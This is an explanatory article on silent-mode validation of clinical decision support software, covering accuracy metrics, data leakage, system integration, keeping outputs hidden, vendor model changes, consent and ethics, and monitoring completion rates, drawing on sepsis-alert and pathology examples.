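# Silent-mode validation of clinical decision support before alerts reach clinicians

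## What a silent run is and what it tests

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule, such as warning a doctor who prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded penicillin allergy. Predictive models estimate the chance of an event from many measurements, and language-model systems answer questions or draft advice in ordinary prose. A hospital can first do a silent run of any of these systems, which means running the software on its current patients while hiding the output from the people who treat them. Go-live is when the alerts first become visible to clinicians.

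### One alert, from the record to the screen

Sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, is a common target for these tools because treatment works better the earlier it starts. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe an alert called COMPOSER in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. The software keeps a current list of patients using messages that the hospital's computers send whenever someone arrives, moves or leaves. Once an hour, it pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications, age, sex and existing illnesses from the electronic record. A neural network uses these to score the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the data are too unlike the training cases, the output is "indeterminate".

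The software then writes the score back into the record, along with the measurements that raised it most. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, a warning appears. The nurse can answer that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that a physician will be told immediately. The warning then stays off for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the answer. After go-live in December 2022, the departments received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

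Much of this doesn't depend on the neural network. If an arrival message goes missing, the patient never gets a score. If a laboratory result reaches the record two hours late, the score is based on an outdated blood sample. A silent run tests every step except showing the warning on the screen and the nurse's response to it.

### What counts as silent

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) defines a silent run as evaluating a model on patients in real time while clinicians are blind to its predictions, so that the predictions cannot influence care. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for managing such runs in pathology, adds that the system should be frozen. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms for "silent trial",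 and hospitals also use the terms "silent mode" and "shadow mode".

People use terms like "silent run" loosely. Before COMPOSER went live in San Diego, physicians reviewed its output as it came in, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. Boussina and colleagues call this a "silent mode trial". It is a sensible way to tune an alert, but accuracy figures gathered before the last adjustment describe a version that never went live. A test needs a locked version, meaning the exact model, rules, threshold and data processing that the hospital intends to switch on.

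*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a Singapore study, uses the term "silent deployment" even more loosely. Five nurses and five junior doctors in a preoperative clinic made their clinical decisions, then typed their questions into a language-model chatbot and read its answers. The answers could not affect decisions already made, but the clinicians could apply what they read to the next patient. The chatbot also received only the questions that someone chose to ask, whereas a sepsis model running silently scores every patient.

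Even when one tool's output is hidden, another algorithm can still influence care. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals switched their alerts to a new version of a sepsis model and left the old version computing scores in the background. Nobody acted on the old version's scores, but clinicians were acting on the new version's alerts for the same patients.

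### How it differs from other tests

Most evaluations of medical AI use past records. Researchers run the model on data from patients whose outcomes are already known and count how often it was right. This is cheap and can cover years of admissions in an afternoon, but it cannot show whether the hospital's live systems will find the right patients, deliver their data and return an answer in time to be useful.

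In a pilot, a few clinicians see the output. Unlike a silent run, a pilot can show whether they understand the alert, trust it or ignore it. But it also exposes patients to the tool's mistakes and makes accuracy harder to measure. For example, if an alert prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

A randomized trial is the way to test whether patients do better because of the tool. It assigns patients, wards or hospitals by chance to have the alert or go without. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, stress that such a trial should compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who lack it, rather than clinicians with the software alone. The San Diego study was not randomized. Boussina and colleagues found sepsis mortality of 9.5% after go-live, against the 11.4% that a statistical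 model projected from the earlier months. They acknowledge that a before-and-after design cannot establish the cause, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

A silent run can't measure a tool's effect on mortality, because it is designed not to change care. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that an alert helps only by changing what clinicians do, and that measures of predictive accuracy don't capture that change. A silent run can still help a hospital stop a bad tool before it reaches patients and decide whether a trial is worth the expense.

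The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto builds this into a fixed order. Its path, as Kwong and colleagues set it out, has three stages:

1. Exploratory development, in which the team builds a model and tests it on past data.
2. The silent run. The clinical team treats patients as usual while separate researchers record the predictions.
3. Prospective clinical evaluation, in which the model's output may influence care.

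During the second stage, the hospital checks the model's accuracy, but also whether patients or data have changed since development, whether the model works less well for some groups than others, whether the tool fits into a clinic visit, and what patients and staff think of it.

Park and colleagues divide the same process into five phases modelled on drug development, from invention (phase 0) through a randomized trial (phase 3) to surveillance after deployment (phase 4). The silent run has no phase of its own but most closely matches phase 1, which includes the first check on real-world data for models built from old records. The drug analogy is imperfect here because a silent run doesn't expose patients to the intervention, since clinicians don't see the alerts.

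### Reading the results

The usual measures of accuracy are all calculated from a table of counts. The example here uses data from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). From March to August 2024, the Massachusetts hospital system Mass General Brigham silently ran a sepsis model from the records vendor Epic across its hospitals. The model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and its version did not change during the run. The table sorts 198,494 hospital visits by whether the patient developed sepsis, under the Sepsis-3 definition, and whether the score reached 9 beforehand. The four inner counts are calculated from the published percentages, so their last digits are approximate.

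| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 9 (would alert) | 4,806 | 37,184 | 41,990 |
| Score stayed below 9 (no alert) | 1,026 | 155,478 | 156,504 |
| Total | 5,832 | 192,662 | 198,494 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 4,806 of 5,832, or 82.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 155,478 of 192,662, or 80.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 4,806 of 41,990, or 11.4%. Clinicians would have to assess almost nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

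The positive predictive value is low because sepsis is rare, occurring in 2.9% of visits. Even a modest error rate among the 192,662 people without the condition produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. If sepsis occurred in only 1% of visits and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to about 4%. A value measured in one group of patients may therefore not hold in another. Joshi and colleagues describe a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Researchers can check its answers only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, the expensive scan that confirms or rules out the disease. The disease's prevalence in that group differs from its prevalence among everyone who gets an electrocardiogram, so the share of correct alerts will differ too.

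Simple accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is misleading here. It is 81% for this table, but software that never raised an alert would score 97%.

Every number so far depends on the threshold of 9. With a higher threshold, the tool would miss more cases but raise fewer false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity. The table gives one point on the curve, a sensitivity of 82.4% at a false-positive rate of 19.3%. The area under the whole curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89 in the same run in which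 nearly eight of nine alerts would have been false, so a hospital that looks only at the AUROC will not learn how many alerts would be false.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model assigns a 20% risk to a hundred patients, about twenty of them should turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles everyone's risk. In the Massachusetts run, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Once the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.05, or five percentage points, which is large when the overall risk is 2.9%.

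### What only live operation reveals

Researchers usually develop models on data from a warehouse, a copy of the hospital's records that specialists have cleaned and reorganized. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that at the University of Michigan, an entry typically took between a day and a week to get from the patient record to the research warehouse. The team's model was meant to estimate every day which inpatients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals, so they had to build a second feed with a delay of under eight hours. They chose eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, because staff may take that long to enter non-urgent information. Staff may also backdate vital signs, so that a reading appears in the old record at a time before it had been entered.

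The team then ran the model for a year on 26,864 hospital stays without showing the scores to the care teams. The AUROC was 0.767, against 0.778 on the previous year's warehouse data, a small drop well within the statistical uncertainty. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and actual outcome, worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. The model's ranking of patients held up better on live data than its risk estimates did. Ötles and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the two data feeds rather than to changes in patients and practice, even though the live year fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic.

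Some inputs in old records did not yet exist when the model would have needed them. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes largely for billing, and according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders typically enter them after discharge, with no record of when the doctor made the diagnosis. In an old record, the codes appear alongside the first day's blood tests, as if both had been available at the same time. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the extreme example of models that predict death in hospital with the help of a code for brain death. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a subtler error, in which an earlier version of its intensive-care model was meant to predict deaths from the first 48 hours of data but also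 used the total length of the stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves or dies.

This is data leakage, and a careful test on past records can catch it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing the information that was visible at the moment of prediction, but someone has to think to do this for each field. A live run automatically limits the model to the information available at the time. The discharge code is blank because the patient is still in the hospital, so a model that relied on it does worse.

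Data formats also change. A different image file type was one reason a Toronto model for reading infants' kidney ultrasounds failed its first silent run. Some problems are operational. Campanella and colleagues mention eligible cases that the software never identifies, computing jobs that crash, and results that arrive too late to be useful.

### How common the practice is

Campanella and colleagues cite a scoping review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. In their own field, the only one they know of that used routinely stained tissue slides is their own. Seventy-five is few compared with the number of organizations using even one vendor's sepsis model. Dutta and colleagues note that by May 2025 Epic reported 125 health care organizations live on the first version of its model and 78 on the second. The comparison is rough because a hospital can run a tool silently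 without publishing the result, and nobody knows how many do.

The published runs are also hard to compare. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Adelaide University's February 2026 announcement of a scoping review led by its researchers, reports wide variation in how teams conduct silent trials and what they measure. Some studies concentrated on technical metrics of little clinical use, and others gave no detail on how the model performed in a clinical setting. The announcement attributes this partly to the absence of formal guidelines.

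CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is an international consortium set up to write such guidelines. It is led by Melissa McCradden, who also co-wrote the Adelaide review and wants silent trials to become mandatory. McCradden and colleagues argue that current practice mainly lacks local evidence of how a tool performs, how safe it is and how fair it is to different patients in the hospital that plans to use it. They say a silent run can supply this evidence, help a hospital choose its alert threshold and test how the tool fits into daily work.

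The record of Epic's first sepsis model gives this argument some support. Dutta and colleagues review studies in which its AUROC was 0.63, 0.77 and 0.83. The studies used three different definitions of sepsis, so differences between hospitals do not explain all of the variation. Still, a hospital considering buying the model could not have predicted from the published figures how well it would perform on its own wards.

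## Setting up a silent run on live patient data

### Stating the use and locking the version

A silent run starts with a written specification of which patients the tool covers, who would get the alert and when, and what that person should then do. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, emergency nurses wanted a reminder about patients with a suspected stroke, who may be unable to swallow safely and can inhale a pill. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team turned that request into a specification. Only emergency nurses would see the alert. When a nurse scanned a drug's barcode, the record system would display the alert if the chart showed signs of a stroke, the drug was for swallowing, and nobody had recorded a swallowing test. Once a nurse confirmed that the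 patient could take drugs by mouth, the alert would stay off for 24 hours.

All of this belongs in the locked version, because changing any part of it changes who gets flagged or how often. For a predictive model, the locked version also includes the code that converts units and fills in missing values. The Dallas team wrote automated tests that compared the alert's settings with the specification. One test found a quiet period of 2 hours instead of the specified 24, an error that would have sent nurses repeat alerts all day.

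Once the tests passed, the team switched the alert on in the live Epic record system with the display turned off. The alert never fired in the wrong situation, but it fired too rarely because the rule looked only for scheduled doses, and emergency doctors often order oral drugs "as needed". The automated tests couldn't have caught this, since they contained the same omission. The team corrected both, watched the hidden alert for about another 24 hours, and then showed it to nurses. A day is long enough to see whether a simple rule fires when it should, but far too short to measure the accuracy of a predictive model.

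Carolinas HealthCare System used a similar function in Cerner, a rival record system, to test an alert for doctors prescribing opioids or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) to patients at risk of misusing them. According to Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016), in *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, the team ran the alert for a month without displaying it, then changed two of its five criteria. One criterion matched patients who should still have had more than 30% of an earlier prescription left. It applied to about 17% of prescriptions, many of them routine refills at scheduled appointments, so the team raised the cutoff to 50%. Another matched patients with three or more recent emergency or urgent-care visits that included opioid treatment. It applied to only 1.58% of prescriptions, and the team lowered the requirement to two visits.

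The hospital then ran the revised rule silently for a second month, so it had figures for both the old and the new criteria.

### Connecting to live data and triggering the tool

Hospitals usually keep several copies of their record system. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* describes three at one Epic site: a testing copy with invented patients, a staging copy with real patient data, and the production system that clinicians use. The staging copy discards any changes the next day. It is useful for finding broken connections, but a silent run needs the production system, where records are updated as patients receive care.

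*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of connecting a model to a record system. It describes software at Stanford that lets researchers run their own models inside the hospital's Epic system. Researchers train the models on data from Stanford's warehouse, but in live use the software reads from the database behind the clinicians' screens. Engineers must therefore match each warehouse field to its live counterpart, and a wrong match feeds the model bad data without an error message.

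DEPLOYR can start a model in two ways. An event trigger runs the model when a clinician takes an action such as signing an order or discharging a patient. Epic's alert function detects the action and sends the patient's identifier to the model, which collects the data it needs and returns a prediction. A time trigger runs the model on every patient in chosen hospital units at set intervals, such as every 15 minutes. Both can run in the background without displaying anything on the screen.

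The silent run should use the same trigger as the finished tool, because the trigger determines which patients get a prediction and how much their charts contain at that point. Corbin and colleagues warn that researchers often build test sets with exclusions that nobody could apply in real time. For example, a researcher working from old records can leave out patients who died within a day of admission, but a live trigger can't exclude them because nobody knows yet who they are.

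The Stanford team tested 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, to discourage tests whose results are easy to guess. Each model ran when a doctor signed the order for the test. Between January 11 and February 15, 2023, all 12 had a lower AUROC than on past records. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 for calcium and from 0.79 to 0.71 for sodium. Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: changes in the data over time, fields that exist in the warehouse but not yet at the moment of prediction, and imperfect matching between the warehouse and the live data. They recommend deciding whether to deploy a model based on its silent-run results. Cloud computing for the run cost less than $300, excluding the cost of the data scientists, engineers and security staff who maintained it.

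Some tools can use older data. At Amsterdam UMC, a model described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) runs each morning on the day's cardiology outpatients and estimates their risk of death or an unplanned hospital stay within two years. A delay of a few hours hardly matters for a two-year prediction, but it would make a sepsis alert too late to be useful.

### Storing the outputs

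For each prediction, DEPLOYR saves the patient's identifier, the time, the input data and the output. A separate program later looks up the outcome. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the program checks after 30 days whether the patient returned. The inputs are worth storing because they let an investigator work out whether a bad prediction came from the model or from the data it received.

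Low scores need to be saved as well as high ones, because without them nobody can calculate how many cases the tool missed or test a different threshold. A silent run is sometimes also the last chance to collect complete outcomes. Once Stanford's models lead doctors to skip blood tests, the results of those tests won't exist. The missing results will be the most predictable ones, as Corbin and colleagues point out, so the models will look worse than they are.

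*Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* reports that a set of hidden palliative-care alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits during the four weeks before three emergency departments launched them. Counts like this can overstate how many alerts clinicians would see, because many alerts, including San Diego's sepsis alert, go quiet for some hours after a clinician responds. Nobody responds during a silent run, so the quiet period never starts and the same patient can set off the alert repeatedly. To estimate the real alert load, the analyst has to apply the quiet periods to the stored data afterwards, using an assumption about how clinicians would have responded.

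### A worked example: STEP

Pathology makes the bookkeeping harder. One patient may have a dozen tissue slides, each a very large image, and the confirming laboratory test can take much longer than the software. STEP, the pathology software that Campanella and colleagues described in August 2026, handles a silent run as a repeating cycle:

1. On a fixed schedule, STEP searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases over a set period, such as the last few days.
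2. It creates one job for each slide and sends it to the hospital's computers.
3. The model analyses the slide and writes a result file containing the score, the model's name and version, and identifiers for the case and slide.
4. STEP collects the finished files and stores them in a database.
5. When outside information arrives later, STEP attaches it to the original result.

Successive searches overlap so that slides that reach the system late can still be found. As a result, STEP finds most slides more than once. It gives each job a key built from the slide's identifier, its storage location, and the model's name and version, and skips the slide if a job with that key already exists. Failed jobs can run again under a separate retry key, which distinguishes them from accidental duplicates.

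Because the key includes the storage location, a slide moved to another folder gets a new key, and the model may analyse it again. If technicians rescan a slide and save it under the same name and location, it keeps its old key, so STEP skips the better image. Either problem could distort the results slightly, and checking for repeated slide identifiers would reveal only the first.

If the model crashes or produces an unreadable file, STEP can record a standard "failed" result so that the slide stays in the data. An audit log lists what STEP found, submitted, completed and failed to complete, and which outside information it added later. Hospitals can also use these records to calculate their completion rate. STEP also stores the settings of each silent run in the database, so it can resume after a restart.

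Campanella and colleagues installed STEP at Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and at the Technical University of Munich. At each site it ran EAGLE, a model that examines ordinary stained slides for signs of a mutation in EGFR, a gene doctors consider when choosing lung cancer drugs. The core software was the same at all three sites, but each hospital had its own connections to its laboratory records and computers.

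These deployments are evidence that the design can move between hospitals, but they show little else. The STEP paper doesn't report the number of slides processed, the failure rate or the turnaround time. It says that the deployments mainly establish technical feasibility, and that STEP cannot show whether a model is safe, clinically effective or accurate elsewhere. Each new hospital still has to build and check its own data connections. STEP doesn't yet use the standard formats for exchanging clinical data, and it works with only a few systems for scheduling computing jobs.

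### Keeping the output hidden

Hidden output is safest outside the patient's record. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) includes this separation in its definition of shadow mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a similar approach at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them.

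However, this leaves the last technical step untested, which is writing the score into the record, as the finished tool will have to do. The Amsterdam team does write its scores there, in what it calls "silent-running mode", together with the five factors that most influenced each score. Researchers can open them, and clinicians may be able to as well if the permissions aren't set carefully.

A score can reach clinicians during a silent run in many ways. DEPLOYR can send one to a column in the patient list, a row among the vital signs, a clinician's message inbox or a stored data field. The patient-list column is easy to overlook because nothing pops up, but anyone who hovers over the number sees how the risk has changed and why. The data field may be worse because other alerts can read it, so a hidden score could trigger a visible warning that seems unrelated to the silent run.

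Even when an alert is hidden from treating clinicians, people can carry information from it into patient care. Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts built what it called a "silent" alert to find patients for research studies. *Use of Electronic Health Records* explains that the alert messaged research coordinators whenever a suitable patient entered the hospital. Treating doctors saw no pop-up, but the coordinators knew about each patient within the day and had a reason to visit the ward. Johns Hopkins ran a COVID-19 risk tool silently in its emergency departments, then made it visible at five hospitals in turn between December 2020 and February 2021. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* reports that clinical leaders at each site could see performance reports, and that the team analysed the silent and visible periods separately. A physician who worked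 at two of the hospitals might have seen the scores at one and applied what they learned at the other. *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)*, a trial in primary care, flagged clinicians who work at several clinics as a source of contamination.

The risk is greatest when a silent run needs clinicians to judge the output while the patient is still in the hospital. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for a children's intensive care unit in Toronto that used trainee doctors from the unit who had no direct responsibility for patients while taking part. This is a sensible rule, but a worried trainee could still say something to a colleague on the unit.

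A hospital can look for leaks in several ways:

- Before the run, sign in with the permissions of a nurse, a junior doctor and a pharmacist, open a test patient with a high score, and look for it in every list, chart view and inbox.
- Search the record system for any other rule or report that reads the field where the score sits.
- During the run, check the access logs for anyone outside the evaluation team who opened the stored outputs.
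- Afterwards, ask clinicians whether they saw the scores. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), a checklist for studies of medical language models, recommends a similar test of blinding, in which evaluators say whether they could tell which answers came from the AI.

The stored data can also help show whether doctors are seeing alerts that should be hidden. Suppose an alert would fire at a score of 9. Patients who peak at 8 and patients who peak at 9 should be almost equally sick, so if nobody can see the alerts, doctors should treat the two groups almost alike. A sudden jump in antibiotic orders at 9 suggests that doctors are seeing the alerts. Corbin and colleagues propose this kind of comparison, known as regression discontinuity, to measure the effect of a visible alert, but it works equally well for detecting a leaked one. It needs many patients near the threshold, and it can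 miss a leak of the raw scores, because doctors who see those may respond gradually rather than at the cutoff.

### When the vendor changes the model

A hospital can lock a model that runs on its own computers, but many language models run on the vendor's. The hospital sends the vendor the question, the patient's details and the name of the model it wants, and that name may refer to whatever version the vendor currently offers. Even if the hospital picks a dated version, the vendor may change the safety filters or background instructions around it, or retire it during the run.

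The hospital's records may show no sign of this. For instance, STEP's duplicate-prevention key includes the model version, but only as the hospital entered it when registering the run. If a vendor replaced the model and kept the version label, results from both models would appear to come from the same version. The hospital would then calculate a single accuracy figure from both, which might not be correct for either model.

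For a language model, the locked version has to include the dated release, the instructions sent with each question, the settings that control how much its answers vary, and any documents it can search. A hospital can ask the vendor to keep all of these fixed during the run and to give notice of any changes. It can also send the same set of invented cases every day to check for changes itself. Language models may word the same answer differently each time, so the hospital should run each case many times before the run starts to learn how much the answers normally vary, and then compare the drug, dose or level of urgency rather than the wording. This will catch a large change but may miss one that affects only cases unlike those in the set.

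If the model changes, the old run ends on the day it changes and a new one begins. When that date is unknown, the outputs between the last normal check and the first abnormal one belong to neither run. Daily checks limit the loss to about a day of data, whereas monthly checks could lose a month. Whether hospitals should have to repeat the test after every update is a separate policy question.

Fixed-rule alerts can start behaving differently even when nobody has edited the rules. Basit and colleagues note that defects commonly come from changes to data codes, medical vocabularies or other parts of the record system. If a laboratory gives a blood test a new code, a rule that looks for the old one stops working. People complain about unwanted alerts, but an alert that has stopped firing can go unnoticed for a long time, especially during a silent run, when nobody expects to see it.

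### Research, quality improvement and consent

Hospitals disagree about whether a silent run counts as research. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board generally has to review research on people, while quality improvement projects can often go ahead without that review. The Dallas team decided its work was not human subjects research and did not go to its board. Stanford's board approved the use of warehouse data for training, but Stanford treated access to live data as hospital operations, limited to quality improvement. A review board at the University of Utah put a cancer-care prediction project in the same category, according to *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*. The Toronto hospital, by contrast, sent its intensive-care protocol to its ethics board. According to the orthopaedic guide,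 silent runs can be expected to go through a faster form of ethics review, and the board must also decide whether the software is a medical device, which would bring further requirements.

The differences between these projects don't explain the split very well. The usual distinction is that quality improvement serves the hospital while research produces general knowledge, yet the Dallas and Stanford teams both published their findings for others to use. Patients face the same risks under either label, since someone may misuse their data, or the output may leak and affect their treatment. It would make more sense for someone outside the project to check the privacy arrangements and emergency plan in every case. British practice shows that this is possible without a full research review. Oxford's hospitals classed a study of digital warning scores as "service evaluation", which did not need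 national ethics review. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation* reports that the team still needed permission from the hospital's medical director and its Caldicott Guardian, the official responsible for patient confidentiality, because the study used patient data without consent.

Silent runs usually proceed without individual consent. The Toronto board waived it because the study did not change care, so the risk was minimal, and because the unit lacked the staff to ask every family. An American board used similar reasoning for a study of a language model that read radiology reports, described in *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*. That board added that the waiver must not harm patients' rights or welfare, and that patients should receive further information later where appropriate. There is also a scientific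 reason to waive consent when testing a sepsis tool, because the tool has to work for people who arrive confused or unconscious, and requiring a signed form would exclude them.

Telling patients about a silent run is separate from asking their permission. Harvard Medical School's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that disclosure is the minimum when an AI trial might affect clinical decisions, since patients may otherwise take part without knowing. That argument applies to a silent run only if its output could reach doctors, through a leak or a plan to warn them in emergencies. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, challenges the four main arguments for disclosure, which appeal to risk, patients' rights, the relevance of the information to their choices, and autonomy. Hatherley is writing about tools that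 doctors use, and if disclosure isn't obligatory for those, it is hard to see why it would be for output that no doctor sees.

Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025), in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, agree that patients often need not be told about AI, but hold that a hospital must get specific consent before it transfers their data to a third party. On that view, the ordinary waiver would not cover a silent run on a hosted model, because the language-model company receives patient records even though doctors never see the output. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, which would also solve most of the version problem.

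### When a hidden output suggests danger

A silent run will eventually flag a patient nobody else is worried about. The closest existing debate is about incidental findings, such as a possible tumour that researchers notice while scanning a healthy volunteer's brain. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (2026) discusses the argument by Julian Koplin and colleagues that researchers have a duty of easy rescue, which requires them to act when the harm is large compared with the burden of preventing it. In their view, the duty covers looking for serious findings as well as reporting them. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* goes further, arguing that volunteers entrust part of their health to researchers when they consent, so researchers owe them more than a passer-by would.

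That second argument doesn't fully apply here, because patients in a silent run usually haven't consented to anything. But they are the hospital's patients, so it owes them more than a brain-imaging laboratory owes its volunteers, and phoning the ward takes almost no effort.

However, Koplin and colleagues limit the duty to findings of high validity and usefulness, and the purpose of a silent run is to find out whether the tool's output has either. In the Massachusetts run described earlier, nearly eight of nine sepsis alerts would have been false. Calling the ward about each alert would distract staff, lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and amount to switching on the alerts before anyone had decided to. *Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging* observes that the principle of doing no harm favours disclosure when a finding signals real danger, and silence when the news would only cause needless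 fear. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article about spotting illness from people's web searches, adds the practical objection that research would be severely restricted if researchers had to treat or advise everyone they identified.

Whether to warn clinicians during a silent run depends largely on whether a person can confirm the danger without relying on the tool. If a silent rule detects a penicillin order for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, a pharmacist can verify both facts in a minute, and withholding the warning after that would be very hard to defend. But a sepsis score just above the threshold may not correspond to anything a doctor could see in the chart. Issuing a warning based on the score alone would mean trusting a tool that has not yet been validated.

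This suggests a narrow rule in which the hospital names a clinician outside the treating team to review possible emergencies. That clinician contacts the ward only if the chart shows a serious, preventable danger that the treating team appears to have missed, and passes on the finding rather than the score. Long-range predictions, such as Amsterdam's two-year risk, would not qualify. Disclosing them would also turn a test done for one purpose into screening for another, without the patient's agreement and even if the patient would rather not know, a problem doctors described in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026).

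The rule should be set before the run starts. *A Just Standard*, which is about brain imaging, points out that researchers will decide borderline cases differently from one another, and that a data scientist is unlikely to have the expertise to recognize an abnormality. In many silent runs, a data scientist is the person most likely to see the output first.

Some hospitals may prefer to store everything and let nobody look until it is too late to act. This gives the cleanest data and avoids agonizing decisions, and patients still get the care they would have had without the tool. But it means choosing not to know, which Koplin and colleagues object to when they say researchers must look. Their objection is strongest for fixed rules that catch plain prescribing errors, and those rules need only a short silent run anyway.

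Warning clinicians during a silent run also affects the results. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 would develop sepsis under ordinary care. The tool flags 240 patients, including 40 of those 50. The reviewer warns the ward about 10 of the 40, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 6 of them.

| What the hospital does | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent throughout | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 240 (17%) |
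| Warns the ward and counts final outcomes | 34 of 44 (77%) | 34 of 240 (14%) |
| Warns the ward and drops those 10 patients | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 230 (13%) |

Counting final outcomes misclassifies the six rescued patients as false alarms. Dropping all ten patients is worse, because it removes only correct alerts. The tool can also look better than it is if a warning prompts extra tests that pick up mild cases nobody would otherwise have recorded.

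A handful of warnings does little damage, and that damage is easy to report. The reviewer should log when each warning was given and what the chart showed then, so the hospital can publish the results with those patients counted both ways. If warnings become frequent, the hospital should end the run and decide what to do about the tool, because its output is already influencing care.

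## Monitoring completion: which cases the run misses

The accuracy figures from a silent run describe only patients with both a timely score and a known outcome. The completion rate is the share of eligible cases that have both. The missing patients are rarely a random sample, and the software's own log may not record them.

### The chain of counts

A case can drop out at any of five steps. The software may fail to find the patient, lack the data it needs, produce no output, or produce its output too late, and the hospital may never find out what happened to the patient. In this invented example, a hospital has 2,000 eligible visits during its silent run.

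| Step | Cases | Share of previous step | Share of all eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 2,000 | | 100% |
| Found by the software | 1,900 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Inputs present | 1,805 | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Output produced | 1,769 | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| Output in time to act | 1,680 | 95.0% | 84.0% |
| Outcome confirmed | 1,596 | 95.0% | 79.8% |

The table uses two formulas:

- Step rate = cases that pass the step ÷ cases that passed the previous step
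- Completion rate = cases that pass every step ÷ eligible cases

The completion rate is also the product of the five step rates: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.798. The run misses 404 visits, about one in five, even though no step loses much more than 5% of its cases. An engineer responsible for only one step would see little to worry about.

The job records in STEP, the pathology software from Campanella and colleagues, cover the middle of this chain, so the hospital has to get the first and last counts from elsewhere. If it plans to review the charts of only a sample of unflagged patients, it should compare completed reviews with planned ones at the last step.

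The team also has to decide what counts as a case. The Massachusetts sepsis model scored each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. A patient would miss only 8 scores in a two-hour outage, but if the patient deteriorated during that time, the tool would miss the case. It is safest to count visits in the chain, decide in advance which scores a visit needs, and separately track the share of scheduled scores that were produced.

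It also helps to run every check on every case, even after one has failed. *ClinLens* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse clinical data, recorded only the first failure in each of 1,010 analyses, and 840 of them failed first at picking out the right hospital episode. The low number of first failures at later steps doesn't mean those steps worked, because few analyses reached them.

### Counting eligible cases independently

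If the software receives no record of a patient's arrival, its log has no entry for that patient, and a completion rate calculated from the log would be too high. In the example above, that rate would be 1,596 of 1,900, or 84%.

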